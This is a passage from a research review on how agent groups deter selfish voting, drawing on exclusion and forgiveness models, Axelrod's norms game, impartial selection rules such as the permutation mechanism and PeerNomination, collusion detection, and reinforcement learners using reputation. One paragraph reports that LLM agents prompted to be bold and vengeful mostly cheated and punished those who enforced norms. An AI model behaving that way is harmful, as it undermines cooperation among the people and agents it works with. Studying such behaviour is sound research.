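Beyond that limit, longer exclusion does not deter more either. An agent that does not intend to reform loses three points a round rather than six, whether the others would have forgiven it after ten rounds or a thousand. If d is 0.9 and the others notice fewer than one selfish vote in nine, no length of exclusion will deter the agent, and they would have to improve detection instead.

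This trade-off arises because an excluded agent can still vote for itself. *Ostracism and Forgiveness* (Ali and Miller, 2016) gives a different reason to forgive, based on victims' willingness to report offences. In its model, people meet in pairs, and only the two partners know whether either shirked. Victims can conceal an offence but cannot invent one.

Suppose Ann shirks on Bob, who is supposed to tell Carol so that both can shun Ann. If they shun her permanently, Bob and Carol have only their own relationship left to lose, so they can trust each other less than before. Bob does better to keep quiet, let Carol work as hard as before, and shirk on her himself. Ali and Miller prove that permanent ostracism therefore supports no more cooperation than if each pair enforced its own bargain. If all three had to reveal everything, they could sustain twice as much effort. Temporary ostracism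 supports more cooperation than permanent ostracism when people are patient enough or the community is large enough, because Bob can still lose future cooperation with Ann.

This argument is weaker for a group that votes in the open, because agents can see votes in the public record without anyone reporting them. It would matter again if agents relied on others to tell them about votes they had missed.

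Longer exclusion can also make participants less selective, because it changes who is competing. *Temporary exclusion in repeated contests* (2024) considers researchers who enter a contest and must sit out a number of rounds if they fail. If the competition stayed the same, a longer ban would make each researcher more selective about what to enter. Because the competition changes too, researchers' standards can rise or fall. As the ban grows without limit, their standards fall until they will enter anything, presumably because so few rivals are left.

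In *Cooperation dynamics between persuasion-prone and persuasion-averse populations under random sequential guidance*, Wang, Hua and colleagues (2026) object that rigid exclusion can remove agents that might have cooperated later, so they model persuasion instead. Some cooperators give up some of their payoff to approach each free rider in random order, stopping once one of them succeeds. The free rider then contributes like everyone else. Cooperation spreads more easily if each failed attempt makes the next more likely to work, and less easily among agents that resist repeated persuasion, especially if the first attempt is unlikely to succeed.

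### Who pays to punish?

In most models of social norms, punishing takes effort, and agents prefer to leave it to someone else. Axelrod's 1986 norms game is the standard example. In *Appearances Can Be Deceiving*, Galan and Izquierdo (2005) rebuilt the game and ran it far longer than Axelrod could.

Twenty agents take turns having a chance to cheat. An agent that cheats gains 3 points, and each of the others loses 1. The agent knows how likely each of the others is to see it, and it cheats if its "boldness" is higher than that probability. An agent that sees the cheating may punish the cheat, depending on its own "vengefulness". The punisher then loses 2 points and the cheat loses 9. After four rounds, the agents with the highest totals leave the most copies of themselves, with occasional random changes.

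Boldness falls at first, because vengeful agents punish cheaters. Then vengefulness falls, because punishing hurts the punisher and brings no benefit in return. Once few agents punish, boldness rises again and cheating becomes widespread, which Axelrod called "a sad but stable state".

Axelrod's remedy was the metanorm, under which agents also punish those who see cheating and let it pass. Cheating stayed rare in all five of his runs, which lasted 100 generations each. Galan and Izquierdo ran the same game 1,000 times for up to a million generations. After 100 generations the norm against cheating almost always held, as Axelrod had found, but in the long run it usually collapsed.

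The norm began to weaken while it was working well. Agents cheated only when hardly anyone was likely to see them, so those that failed to punish cheating were also unlikely to be caught. With almost no cheating to respond to, vengefulness could also drift downwards by chance without affecting agents' scores. By the time an agent cheated openly, too few others were willing to punish it.

Axelrod's result also relied on extreme penalties. An agent could gain at most 3 points a round by cheating but could lose up to 3,078 for failing to punish cheaters. When Galan and Izquierdo divided the cost and size of these second-order punishments by ten, the norm soon collapsed. Surprisingly, when they raised the reward for cheating from 3 points to 10, the norm held in almost all runs, because agents then cheated often enough for others to catch those that failed to punish it.

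Voters can punish a selfish agent by ranking it last without losing points themselves, but they don't gain any either. In the six-agent group, a responsible agent that ranks the others at random scores as well as one that consults their records. If two of an agent's five neighbours stop consulting records, the agent averages 5.4 points by always voting selfishly, still less than the 6 it gets by voting responsibly. If three stop, it averages 6.6, so voting selfishly is again the better choice. The scores give agents no reason to keep consulting records, and if reading them takes any effort, agents have a reason to stop.

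Clark, Fudenberg and Wolitzky (2019), in *Simple Records Support Robust Indirect Reciprocity*, raise the same objection to an older family of models, in which agents help only those with a good image. An agent in these models gains nothing by checking a partner's image. In their own model, agents meet in pairs and choose whether to cooperate. Each agent's record counts how often it has failed to cooperate, and two agents cooperate only if both counts are below a limit, K.

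This gives agents a strict reason to follow the rule, but only in certain games. If two cooperators earn 1 point each and two defectors earn nothing, let g be the extra gain from defecting on a cooperator and l the loss from cooperating with a defector. Clark and colleagues prove that the rule can work only if

g < l / (1 + l)

If l is 2.5, for example, g must be below about 0.71. This condition is hard to meet because a refusal to cooperate goes on an agent's record even if the partner deserved it. The record must matter enough that the agent cooperates with good partners, but not so much that it also cooperates with bad ones.

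A ballot avoids this difficulty because observers can distinguish putting a selfish agent last from putting oneself first. This is an advantage of voting as a means of punishment, though it does not give agents a positive reason to punish.

Clark and colleagues also allow for mistakes in the record. If the limit K is too low, errors eventually give nearly everyone a bad record, and if it is too high, agents can defect freely until they get close to it. A higher K can also create a tipping point. In one of their examples, when K is one, the population reaches the same level of cooperation whatever records it starts with. When K is two, a population that starts with bad enough records ends up at the lowest of three possible levels.

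A rule can give agents a reason to read records by lowering the reputations of those that ignore them. Sasaki and Uchida (2025), in *Integrated strong reciprocity enables productive punishment and protective defection*, study such a rule in a game where agents meet once and can help each other. To keep a good reputation, an agent that has received help must pass it on. If it has received none, it must help partners with good reputations and give up some of its own payoff to punish those with bad ones. An agent that helps everybody breaks the rule when it helps a free rider, so it gets a bad reputation too.

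Sasaki and Uchida assume a very large population in which everyone sees the same reputations and nobody makes mistakes. Depending on its initial mix, the population ends up with either only free riders or a stable mix of free riders and agents that follow the rule. Without the remaining free riders, nobody could tell indiscriminate helpers from rule-followers. If punishment is effective enough relative to the payoff punishers give up, it also makes the population better off on average.

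A voting group could easily copy this rule by counting it as a fault to rank a selfish agent above a responsible one. The rule would have the same limitation there, since a group without selfish agents cannot check which agents still read the records.

Second-order punishment can also work against responsible agents. In *Evolution of Social Norms in LLM Agents using Natural Language* (Horiguchi et al., 2024), language models played Axelrod's norms game while discussing it. According to *In Search of Machine Normativity* (2026), when the prompts told the models to be very bold and very vengeful, almost all of them cheated in two of ten runs. In those runs, agents punished those that had punished cheating, because they thought such punishment disrupted order. A metanorm supports whatever most agents are already doing, and in a selfish group that could mean voting down anyone who objects.

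### Exclusion that pays for itself

Unlike fining an agent, excluding it from a shared benefit lets the others divide its share. *The evolution of cooperation by social exclusion* (Sasaki and Uchida, 2012) shows how much this can matter. In its model, each of the n members of a group may contribute an amount c to a common pool. The contributions are multiplied by r, which is smaller than n, and everyone gets an equal share. Some contributors are also excluders, which pay a fee for each free rider they shut out. In the main version, exclusion never fails, an excluded agent gets nothing, and excluders can identify free riders at no charge.

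In groups of five where c is 1, r is 3 and the fee is 0.4, a lone excluder among four free riders pays 1 into the pool and 1.6 to shut them out, then takes all 3 units. It gains 0.4 while the free riders get nothing, so other agents copy it. A lone punisher that only fined the free riders would have to share the pool with them and also pay for the fines.

Excluders can take over from any starting point if the fee is below

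(r − 1)c / (n − 1)

which is 0.5 in this example. Above that, the outcome depends on the start. With a fee of 1, excluders need to make up more than half of a population in which everyone else is a free rider.

Contributors that leave exclusion to others save the fee, but they do not replace the excluders. If excluders become rare, free riders soon appear in groups that have none, and the contributors in those groups lose more than they saved. As long as a few agents occasionally switch to free riding, the population in the example settles at about one excluder in eight agents. Punishers in Axelrod's game had no such gain to sustain their numbers.

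Excluding selfish agents by vote is at least as rewarding. In the six-agent group, the other four average 7.2 points instead of 6 when two members are selfish, and in the 2009 simulation the agents that received nothing kept contributing to the bank. But this gain goes to all responsible agents, including those that ignore the voting records. An agent has a self-interested reason to read the records only if its vote is likely to decide whether a selfish agent collects.

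Free detection is a crucial assumption. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *Evolutionary dynamics in the public goods games*, used the same numbers as in the example but added a monitoring fee of 0.1, which excluders pay whether or not they find a free rider. The stable mix of excluders and other contributors gave way to an endless cycle in which excluders displaced free riders, contributors that skipped monitoring displaced excluders, and free riders returned once nobody was monitoring. When the monitors instead fined free riders if there were few of them and excluded them only above a certain number, all three types coexisted in a stable mix, though free riders were often the largest group.

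The timing of exclusion also matters. In *Early exclusion leads to cyclical cooperation in repeated group interactions*, Liu, Xiao and colleagues (2022) assume that each group plays for ten rounds on average. Excluders give up some of their payoff to monitor the group, and they permanently expel all free riders in a fixed round. Until then, free riders share in the benefits. With the same numbers as before, exclusion in any of the first eight rounds produces the familiar cycle. If excluders wait until the ninth, free riders gain so much beforehand that they take over the whole population.

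Cooperation over a full cycle is highest when exclusion is immediate. In simulations of 100 agents with random changes of strategy, the population had many contributors and some excluders most of the time, provided exclusion came early. The model does not cover forgiveness, because excluded agents never return during a game. Liu and colleagues leave re-entry for later work.

In a voting group, the effort of keeping and reading records is the closest equivalent to the monitoring fee. If a chair publishes every ballot and agents can check it with almost no effort, the group is closer to the 2012 model, in which exclusion can last. If agents have to search for the information themselves, they may stop looking once selfish votes become rare, and selfish voting can then return.

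## Voting rules under which a vote for oneself is useless

A voting record protects a group only as long as its members keep reading it. A group can instead adopt a voting rule under which agents gain nothing by voting for themselves, so nobody has to watch for selfish votes or punish the agents who cast them.

Banning self-votes is not enough to prevent selfish voting. Suppose A and B lead a contest for one prize with two votes each, and one of B's votes is from A. If A votes for a weaker candidate instead, A wins outright. *Manipulation and Peer Mechanisms* (Olckers and Walsh, 2022), a survey of contests in which the competitors choose the winner, also finds that competitors are tempted to mark down their closest rivals.

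An impartial rule removes both temptations by ensuring that an agent's vote cannot change its own chance of winning. De Clippel, Moulin and Tideman introduced the idea in 2008 for dividing a resource among people who propose one another's shares. Holzman and Moulin then applied it to choosing winners, and *Sum of Us* (Alon, Fischer and colleagues, 2009) separately did the same.

### What impartiality costs

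Suppose that A and B vote for each other and the rule must pick one of them. If the rule doesn't use randomness, it has to break the tie, say in A's favour. Now suppose B withdraws its vote. B's own vote must not affect B's chances, so B still loses, and A wins with no votes although B has one.

Larger groups have the same problem. Alon and colleagues proved that if agents may abstain, any impartial rule that picks a fixed number of winners without using chance will sometimes pick only agents with no votes while another agent has some. This is true even if everyone but one agent wins. Their example is the television show *Survivor*, in which a tribe votes out one member at a time. If each member could instead name one other that it trusted, no such rule could always save a member who was the only one with any votes. Holzman and Moulin showed that even when every agent must name exactly one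 other, an impartial rule without chance must sometimes choose an agent nobody named or reject one that everybody else named.

Random draws make the problem less severe. Researchers judge these rules by the share of the top vote count that they guarantee, which is the winner's average number of votes divided by the highest number any agent received, in the worst case. Suppose A and B vote for each other and a fair coin picks the winner. If B withdraws its vote, an impartial rule must keep B's chance of winning at one half. B now has the only vote, so the winner has half a vote on average while the top count is one. With any other odds, one of the two would have a smaller chance, and the average would be even lower if that agent withdrew its vote. No impartial rule can therefore guarantee more than half of the top count.

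### Splitting the voters or putting them in order

Six agents each cast one vote. A, C and D vote for B, B and E vote for C, and F votes for D. B therefore has three votes, C has two and D has one.

In its simplest form, Alon and colleagues' partition rule makes each agent a voter or a candidate by coin toss. Only votes from voters for candidates count. If A, C and F are the voters, B gets two votes, D gets one and B wins. If B, C and E are the voters, none of them votes for a candidate, and the rule picks A, D or F at random. An agent's vote can't help it win, because voters cannot win and candidates' votes do not count. The rule guarantees only a quarter of the top count, since the most popular agent is a candidate half the time and, on average, only half of its supporters are then voters.

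*Optimal Impartial Selection* (Fischer and Klimm, 2013) introduced the permutation mechanism, which wastes fewer votes. The mechanism takes the agents in random order and keeps a provisional leader. It compares each new agent with the leader by counting the votes of the agents already considered, except the leader's own vote. The new agent takes the lead if it has at least as many votes as the leader. The table follows the order F, A, D, C, B, E.

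| Next agent | Its votes so far | Leader's votes so far | Leader afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| F | – | – | F |
| A | 0 | F has 0 | A |
| D | 1 (from F) | A has 0 | D |
| C | 0 | D has 1 | D |
| B | 2 (from A and C) | D has 1 | B |
| E | 0 | B has 3 | B |

D's vote for B counts only after B has overtaken D without it, so D could not have saved itself by voting for someone else.

*A Near-Optimal Mechanism for Impartial Selection* (Bousquet, Norin and Vetta, 2014) gives a short proof that the mechanism guarantees one half. In a random order, the number of B's three supporters who come before B is equally likely to be zero, one, two or three, so the average is 1.5. Either B takes the lead with those votes or the leader already has at least as many, and the leading count never falls. The winner therefore has at least 1.5 votes on average, which is half of B's total.

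Fischer and Klimm showed that the guarantee rises to 7/12 if nobody abstains. Cembrano, Fischer and Klimm (2023), in *Improved Bounds for Single-Nomination Impartial Selection*, raised it to two thirds for groups in which everyone casts exactly one vote, as in the example. They also proved that the best guarantee an impartial rule can give for such groups is between 0.669 and 0.724.

These limits come from cases in which even the most popular agent has only a few votes. Bousquet and colleagues proved that when the leading candidate has many votes, the permutation mechanism guarantees nearly three quarters of them, and that their "slicing mechanism" comes arbitrarily close to the full count. The slicing mechanism first draws a small random sample of agents, who can vote but not win. It uses their votes to estimate how popular the other agents are, then considers those agents from least to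 most popular, so that most votes already count when it reaches the strongest candidates.

The guarantee also improves when there are several winners, as there usually are when agents share a stock. *Deterministic Impartial Selection with Weights* (Cembrano, Griesbach and Stahlberg, 2023) reports that known rules guarantee one half for a single winner, and its formula gives about 0.61 for five.

Fischer and Klimm note that the permutation mechanism cannot count votes anonymously. This drawback hardly matters to a group whose ballots are public.

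### Letting the number of winners vary

Much of the loss from making a voting rule impartial comes from having to pick a fixed number of winners. Mattei, Turrini and Zhydkov (2020), in *PEERNOMINATION*, drop that requirement and consider each agent separately. In their rule, PeerNomination, each of n agents ranks m others, and the aim is to select about k winners. Each reviewer nominates the agents in the top fraction k/n of its list. An agent wins if at least half of its reviewers nominate it, so its own rankings don't affect whether it wins. With fifteen agents, five places and six reviews each, an agent wins if at least three of its six reviewers put it in their top two.

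When the top k/n of a list is not a whole number of places, the rule nominates the agent in the next place with probability equal to the remaining fraction. This can make the number of winners unpredictable. Mattei and colleagues give an example with three agents and one place, in which A ranks B first, B ranks C first and C ranks A first. The top third of a two-agent list is two thirds of a place, so each agent wins with probability 2/3, independently of the others. All three win with probability 8/27, and nobody wins with probability 1/27.

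If these were the three agents from the start of this report, each would request three units a round from a stock that takes in three. On average, two of them would collect, so the stock would lose three units a round. The rule does better when reviewers mostly agree. With 130 agents, nine accurate reviews each and 30 places, it selects slightly more than 27 agents on average, and changing the number of nominations a little brings this close to 30.

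A group that cannot have extra winners could use Exact Dollar Partition, which Aziz, Lev and colleagues proposed in *Strategyproof Peer Selection using Randomization, Partitioning, and Apportionment* (2016). It splits the agents into clusters, and each agent divides one point among agents in other clusters. Each cluster gets winning places roughly in proportion to the points it receives, and its highest scorers fill them. This method always selects exactly the required number of winners, but PeerNomination was more accurate in Mattei and colleagues' simulations.

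The 2008 design also rewards agents for reaching a threshold rather than for beating a fixed number of rivals, so it needs only small changes to become impartial within a round. If the chair ignored self-rankings and the group fixed τ before the ballot, an agent's score would depend only on the others' votes. In the six-agent group, an agent whose neighbours ranked three others at random would average six points however it voted. This would be true even if all the others were selfish, whereas the voting record made responsible voting worthwhile only if at least two of the other five were responsible.

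### Combining a rule with a record

Impartial rules can still give careless reviewers as much influence as careful ones. *Peer Selection with Noisy Assessments* (Lev, Mattei and colleagues, 2021) therefore extends PeerNomination by giving less weight to reviewers who often disagree with others about the same candidates.

Naively weighting reviews by how reliable each reviewer appears would bring manipulation back. Suppose A reviews B harshly, and both review C. B could deliberately disagree with A about C to make A look unreliable, so that A's review of B counted for less. Lev and colleagues prevent this by splitting the agents into two halves and having each agent review only agents in the other half. If A reviews B, the two are in different halves and never review the same candidate.

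In simulations of 200 agents with seven reviews each and 40 places, the weights made little difference when 90 percent of the reviewers were accurate, but they helped more as the share of random reviewers grew. Even when half of the reviewers tended to reverse the true order, the best version found over 40 percent of the agents that deserved to win. But the method rates reviewers by their agreement with one another, so it cannot work when too few of them are accurate. A voting record has a similar weakness when most of the group is selfish.

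The weights come from a single round, so they are not yet a record of past accuracy. A group that votes repeatedly could carry the weights into later rounds, but an agent could then discredit a reviewer that might judge it later. Keeping the same two halves permanently would prevent this, but agents in the same half could never judge one another.

In *Impartial Selection with Predictions*, Cembrano, Fischer and Klimm (2025) give the permutation mechanism an outside prediction of who will have the most votes. The mechanism places that agent last in the order, where nearly all the votes for it can count. If everyone casts one vote, the winner has the top count whenever the prediction is right, and at least half of it on average when the prediction is wrong. A voting record could supply the prediction. The rule would stay impartial within each round because the record contains only earlier votes.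 However, a responsible vote could improve an agent's chances in later rounds.

### Reckless votes on the threshold

Impartial selection does not prevent selfish votes on the threshold τ. An agent that cannot add to its own score can still vote to set τ to zero and collect with any score.

The group could fix τ permanently, but then it could not adapt when agents come and go. It could also calculate τ from earlier ballots, as the chair does in the 2008 design when it works out what the best value would have been. Mattei and colleagues warn against a similar step in PeerNomination. If the chair adjusted the number of nominations after seeing the reviews, agents could submit false reviews so that too few candidates won and the chair had to relax the standard. In the 2008 design, an agent could scatter its points among weak candidates to lower the score of the last agent served, which would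 lower the next τ.

Another possible rule would give each agent its own threshold, equal to the median of what the others propose. No agent could then lower its own threshold. But each would help set the others' thresholds and would benefit from setting them too high, because that would leave more of the stock for itself. If all agents did this, none would collect.

A voting record shows reckless votes directly, but the group still needs enough responsible voters to win the vote on τ. A surplus in the bank can also make a reckless vote look reasonable.

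### Careless ranking

Under an impartial rule, an agent's ballot cannot affect its own chances. Olckers and Walsh point out that this leaves the agent indifferent between an honest report and any other, so the rule can still lead to a bad outcome that nobody has a reason to correct. If judging the others takes any effort, a selfish agent will fill in its ballot at random.

The United States National Science Foundation tried to reward careful reviewing in a pilot scheme for research grants. Each applicant ranked seven rival proposals, and the applicant's own proposal gained bonus points if those rankings were close to the consensus. Aziz and colleagues object that this encourages reviewers to guess what others will say rather than give their own opinion. The scheme was also not impartial, since applicants' rankings affected the scores of their own proposals.

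A voting record lets the group check ballots without relying on consensus, by counting it as a fault to rank a selfish agent above a responsible one. But the group cannot use this rule to tell whether agents took any care in ranking others with equally good records. And if the record fully determines the correct ballot, the chair could rank the agents itself without a vote, which would make the chair the central enforcer that the 2008 design was meant to avoid.

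### Vote trading

Within a single round, impartiality offers almost no protection against two agents who agree to support each other. Alon and colleagues proved that an impartial rule that also prevents pairs of agents from gaining by a joint lie can guarantee at most k/(n − 1) of the top count when it picks k winners from n agents. With five winners among fifteen agents, that is 36 percent, compared with 33 percent for a lottery that ignores the votes.

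Trading votes across rounds is even easier. A can rank B first in one round, and B can rank A first in a later one. Neither ballot affects the voter's own chances in the round in which it is cast, so a rule can be impartial in every round and still allow the trade. A partition rule that redraws its groups each round would delay the trade, because B can return the vote only when B is a voter and A is a candidate.

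A voting record shows both votes in a trade, but it looks the same when two responsible agents rank each other highly on merit. The voting record is most useful against trades that rank an agent with a bad record above one with a good record, because these break the ranking rule whatever the motive.

Research on peer review suggests that other trades are hard to detect. In *On the Detection of Reviewer-Author Collusion Rings From Paper Bidding*, Jecmen, Shah and colleagues (2024) planted rings of colluding reviewers in data on who wrote each paper and who asked to review it. When ten reviewers asked for all of one another's papers, the group identified by the best detection method overlapped with the planted ring by only 31 percent on average. Ballots are better evidence than requests to review, and *Detecting Collusion in Peer Review* (2026) reports good detection results using the evaluations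 themselves, even with several rings at once. But its method assumes that colluders have recognisably similar academic backgrounds, and its tests also use planted rings, because nobody has a set of real reviews with known colluders.

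## Do reinforcement learners learn to respond to reputation?

In the six-agent example, all-responsible and all-selfish groups were both stable. A voting record is of little use if learning agents all end up voting selfishly. The 2008 agents only had to learn whether to vote selfishly or responsibly, because Carr and colleagues had programmed how they judged and ranked one another. In later simulations, agents learn more of this themselves.

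Most of these simulations study indirect reciprocity, in which an agent that helps one partner is rewarded by others who know it helped. They record moves in cooperation games rather than votes, so they are only indirect evidence about voting. The usual game is the donation game, in which a donor can give up an amount c so that its partner gains a larger amount b. Donating counts as cooperating and refusing as defecting. If both partners choose at the same time, the game is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does better by defecting whatever the other does, although both do better if both cooperate than if both defect.

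### Agreeing on what a reputation means

Anastassacos, García and colleagues (2021), in *Cooperation and Reputation Dynamics with Reinforcement Learning*, paired ten Q-learners at random to play the prisoner's dilemma. Each agent had a label, 1 or 0, that its partner could see. After each game, a central observer labelled an agent 1 if it had cooperated with a 1 or defected against a 0, and 0 otherwise. Evolutionary models predict 70 to 75 percent cooperation under this rule when cooperating gives the partner five times what the cooperator gives up. The Q-learners cooperated hardly more than they did under a rule that labelled everyone 0. Even when the partner gained ten times what the cooperator gave up, they cooperated only about 40 percent of the time.

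One difficulty is that the labels have no built-in meaning. Under this rule, an agent that cooperates only with 1s always earns a 1, and an agent that cooperates only with 0s always earns a 0. A population of either kind cooperates fully, but when the two kinds meet, both defect. An agent therefore benefits from using labels only if enough others already read them the same way. Early in training, agents act almost at random, so their labels carry little information, and each learner treats the others' behaviour as fixed. Most learners settled on defecting with everyone.

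Agents also have to agree on how to assign the labels. In a second version, a randomly chosen third agent judged each game, and the agents had to learn how to judge. Judging brought no direct reward, and accurate labels were useful only if other agents also gave and used them. These populations also learned to defect.

Anastassacos and colleagues tried two remedies. They first replaced some learners with "seeds", agents that always cooperated with 1s and defected against 0s. When the central observer assigned the labels and b was five times c, two seeds in a group of ten were enough for the learners to reliably adopt the same policy. The second remedy was an introspective reward, a weighted average of what an agent had earned and what it would have earned against a copy of itself. This reward favours cooperation, since two defectors earn nothing from each other, but it does not determine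 which label to favour. Cooperation peaked at about 75 percent because the population sometimes split over which label that was.

With both remedies, cooperation reached at least 90 percent when seeds made up five percent of the population. The task was much harder when agents also had to learn how to judge. Even when half the population were seeds, the learners cooperated with one another only 30 percent of the time. Introspective rewards raised this to 80 percent.

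By this standard, the selfish newcomers in the 2008 study had an easy task. They joined a group in which two thirds of the agents already ranked others by reputation, and every agent judged votes by the same rule.

Q-learners can sometimes manage without seeds. Geng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to cooperate in a changing world*, worked out when cooperation is stable among learners if a refusal to help always damages an agent's reputation. An agent that refuses a partner in good standing saves c. If its next partner sees the bad reputation, which happens with probability q, the agent loses b in the next round. When γ is the discount factor, cooperation is stable if

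γq > c/b

In Geng and colleagues' simulation, b was five times c, q was 0.9 and γ was 0.999. All 100 agents started as defectors and learned to cooperate with partners in good standing. However, the researchers had programmed them to defect against partners in bad standing, so they did not have to learn to punish.

In further simulations, agents that began by always defecting also learned to cooperate under eight more elaborate rules, including the one Anastassacos and colleagues had used. The 2021 agents rarely reached cooperation, although it was stable for them too. With γ at 0.99 and c/b at 0.2, they easily met the condition for stability. Geng and colleagues attributed their agents' escape from defection to chance, because each agent learned from small samples of experience that sometimes made cooperation look better than it was on average. Geng and colleagues also reduced random choices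 from 100 percent to one percent during training, whereas Anastassacos and colleagues kept them at ten percent.

### Which refusals count against an agent

In research on indirect reciprocity, a "social norm" is the rule that assigns an agent a reputation based on how it acts. The four common norms differ in the reputation they assign to an agent whose partner has a bad reputation.

| Norm | Helps a good partner | Refuses a good partner | Helps a bad partner | Refuses a bad partner |
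|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image scoring | Good | Bad | Good | Bad |
| Simple standing | Good | Bad | Good | Good |
| Stern judging | Good | Bad | Bad | Good |
| Shunning | Good | Bad | Bad | Bad |

Anastassacos and colleagues' central observer used stern judging, which resembles the ballot rule against ranking a selfish agent above a responsible one.

Smit and Santos (2024), in *Learning Fair Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games with Indirect Reciprocity*, tested such norms on 50 Q-learners, 45 in a majority group and five in a minority. Each agent's reputation recorded how the norm judged its latest decision to help or refuse. Agents learned when to help based on the recipient's reputation and whether the recipient belonged to their own group. When an agent received help, it credited the benefit to its own last decision as a donor.

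Smit and Santos first calculated which combinations of norms and strategies were stable. If the majority always refused to help, the minority could not keep up cooperation even among its own members, but a minority that always refused did not stop the majority from cooperating among themselves. They then let the agents learn, with b set to ten times c. Under some norms that could support fair cooperation in theory, the learners often failed to reach it, though under stern judging they fell only slightly short. When b was smaller, the outcome even under stern judging depended on how many agents started out willing to help partners in good standing.

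A group can also judge its own members by one norm and outsiders by another. In *Fairness and Cooperation between Independent Reinforcement Learners through Indirect Reciprocity* (2024), Smit and Santos combined stern judging within groups with image scoring between them. Some populations learned to cooperate fairly, but often only the majority benefited. A voting group would run a similar risk if established members judged newcomers' votes and their own by different standards.

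### Answering one agent or the whole group

An agent may know who behaved selfishly and still be unable to respond to that agent alone. In *Navigating the N-Person Prisoners' Dilemma*, Tcaci and Huyck compare two ways of playing a repeated prisoner's dilemma in a group. Each move, which they call a "vote", is a choice to cooperate or defect and does not allocate resources. In the pairwise version, each agent makes a separate move towards every other agent. In the neighbourhood version, each agent makes a single move that affects the whole group.

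One Q-learner played 5,000 rounds with partners that used tit-for-tat, copying the other agent's action from the previous round. In the neighbourhood version, these partners cooperated with a probability equal to the share of the others that had just cooperated. The table shows the Q-learner's rate of cooperation over the last 50 rounds.

| Tit-for-tat partners | Separate move for each partner | One move for the whole group |
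|---|---|---|
| 4 | 93% | 68% |
| 6 | 94% | 48% |
| 24 | 92% | 12% |

The payoffs help explain the gap. Two cooperators earn 3 points each, but when an agent defects on a cooperator, the defector earns 5 and the cooperator earns 0. With separate moves, an agent gains 2 points by defecting once, then loses 3 in the next round when its partner retaliates. Cooperating is therefore better for any agent with a discount factor above 2/3.

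With one move and 24 partners, a defection still gains 2 points, but it lowers each partner's chance of cooperating in the next round by only 1/24. If the agent goes back to cooperating, its losses again add up to 3 points on average, but spread over dozens of rounds. These losses outweigh the gain only if the discount factor exceeds 48/49, or about 0.98.

A longer memory can help an agent connect a defection with later losses. In groups of two Q-learners and one tit-for-tat agent, Q-learners that remembered two rounds drifted towards 20 percent cooperation in the neighbourhood version. Those with three rounds of memory and a high discount factor cooperated about 72 percent of the time. Tcaci and Huyck do not report how much each change contributed. Longer memory also becomes impractical in larger groups. Three agents have 64 possible two-round histories and 512 possible three-round histories,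 but 25 agents have more than 33 million possible histories for a single round.

A personal record is more useful if the other agents can target their response. An agent's vote on τ affects the whole group, but the others can rank that agent last without harming anyone else, so they can respond to individuals as in the pairwise version. A record alone would not have helped the tit-for-tat partners in the neighbourhood version, because any retaliation would have harmed every member of the group.

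### Paying agents for a good reputation

An agent can gain from a good reputation because others treat it better, or because its designer has made reputation part of its reward. The designer's reward is easier to learn from, since the agent doesn't have to wait for others to respond, but it only affects agents whose designers include it.

*Bottom-Up Reputation Promotes Cooperation with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Ren, Yao and colleagues, 2025) introduces a method with such a payment, called Learning with Reputation Reward (LR2). In its experiments, 400 agents on a grid each played the prisoner's dilemma with their four neighbours, making the same move towards all of them. The neighbours then scored the agent, and a running average of these scores, from 0 to 1, became its reputation.

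Each LR2 agent has one neural network that chooses moves and another that scores neighbours. The scoring network learns to give scores that lead neighbours to behave in ways that benefit the agent itself, with a penalty for disagreeing with other agents' scores. Reputation enters the reward as a multiplier:

reward = game payoff × (β + (1 − β) × reputation)

If β is 0.5, an agent with a reputation of 1 keeps its whole payoff and one with a reputation of 0 keeps half. Mutual cooperation yields 1 per partner. If defecting on a cooperator yields 1.3, a defector with a reputation of 0 receives a reward of 0.65, less than the 1 that a cooperator with a reputation of 1 would receive from the same partner.

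Ren and colleagues compared LR2 with agents that saw only their neighbours' past moves, and with agents that saw reputations but received no reward for them.

| Average cooperation | Defecting pays 1.1, being exploited costs 0.1 | Defecting pays 1.3, being exploited costs 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Agents see past moves only | 0% | 0% |
| Agents see reputations without payment | 95% | 0% |
| LR2 | 100% | 98% |

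When the temptation to defect was small, agents learned to cooperate from the information alone. When it was larger, they needed the payment.

LR2 is also fragile. In a slightly harder game, cooperation fell from 82 percent to 35 percent when a tenth of the agents cared only about their game payoffs, and to zero when three tenths did. Cooperation also collapsed when each agent faced eight opponents per round. The sensitivity to payoff-driven agents is a serious weakness because, outside a simulation, nobody can be sure that newcomers to an open group will value reputation for its own sake.

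Ren and colleagues also tested fixed norms and concluded that LR2 consistently did better, but their figures only partly support this. When the payoff for defecting was 1.3, image scoring produced 80 percent cooperation, almost as much as LR2. At 1.37, simple standing produced 37 percent and LR2 only 15, although LR2 reached 92 percent with a stronger reward for reputation.

Stern judging, which had worked well for Smit and Santos, produced no cooperation. A likely reason is that agents on the grid make one move for all four neighbours, so they cannot help the good ones and refuse the bad ones at the same time, as stern judging requires.

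*Gossip Agents* (Wu and Silva, 2026) adds reputation to the reward instead of multiplying the reward by it. Fifteen agents played the prisoner's dilemma in random groups of five that changed every round. A fixed rule turned their recorded moves into marks. Cooperators got a good mark from everyone in their group, and defectors got a bad mark from each agent that had cooperated with them. Agents averaged their opinions with those of others within a set distance. An agent's reputation, between −1 and 1, was the population's average opinion of it over recent rounds.

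Agents with this system cooperated in about 95 percent of rounds, however far their opinions travelled, while agents without reputations learned to defect. But the reward for reputation may be enough to explain this. In a group of cooperators, an agent that defects raises its game payoff from 2 to 3, but its reputation eventually drops from 1 to −1. Its total reward therefore falls from 3 to 2, even if nobody treats it any differently. Wu and Silva did not test agents that could see reputations but were not rewarded for their own, so the result does not show whether agents would have learned to cooperate just because others treated them differently.

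Wu and Silva's other game, Harvest, is closer to a group with a shared stock. Ten agents collect apples, which grow back more slowly when few are left nearby and never return to a stripped patch. An agent can also fire a beam that temporarily removes another from play. The record covers harvesting and use of the beam, and an agent's reputation suffers if others see it take one of the last two apples in view, stand in a stripped area, or fire at an agent in good standing.

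Agents with reputations each collected more than 110 apples per episode, compared with about 50 for agents without them. They also used the beam less. These totals exclude the reward for reputation, so the group did manage its stock better. But an agent with a perfect reputation earned an extra point at each of an episode's several hundred steps, so it could earn more from its reputation than from all its apples.

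When agents shared their opinions with the whole population, they collected the most apples but divided them less equally. Wu and Silva suggest that agents with bad reputations became targets for everyone and had little chance to recover. Local sharing kept most of the gains without this inequality. A public voting record resembles sharing with the whole population, so forgiveness matters more when the record is public.

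### Learning only from how others respond

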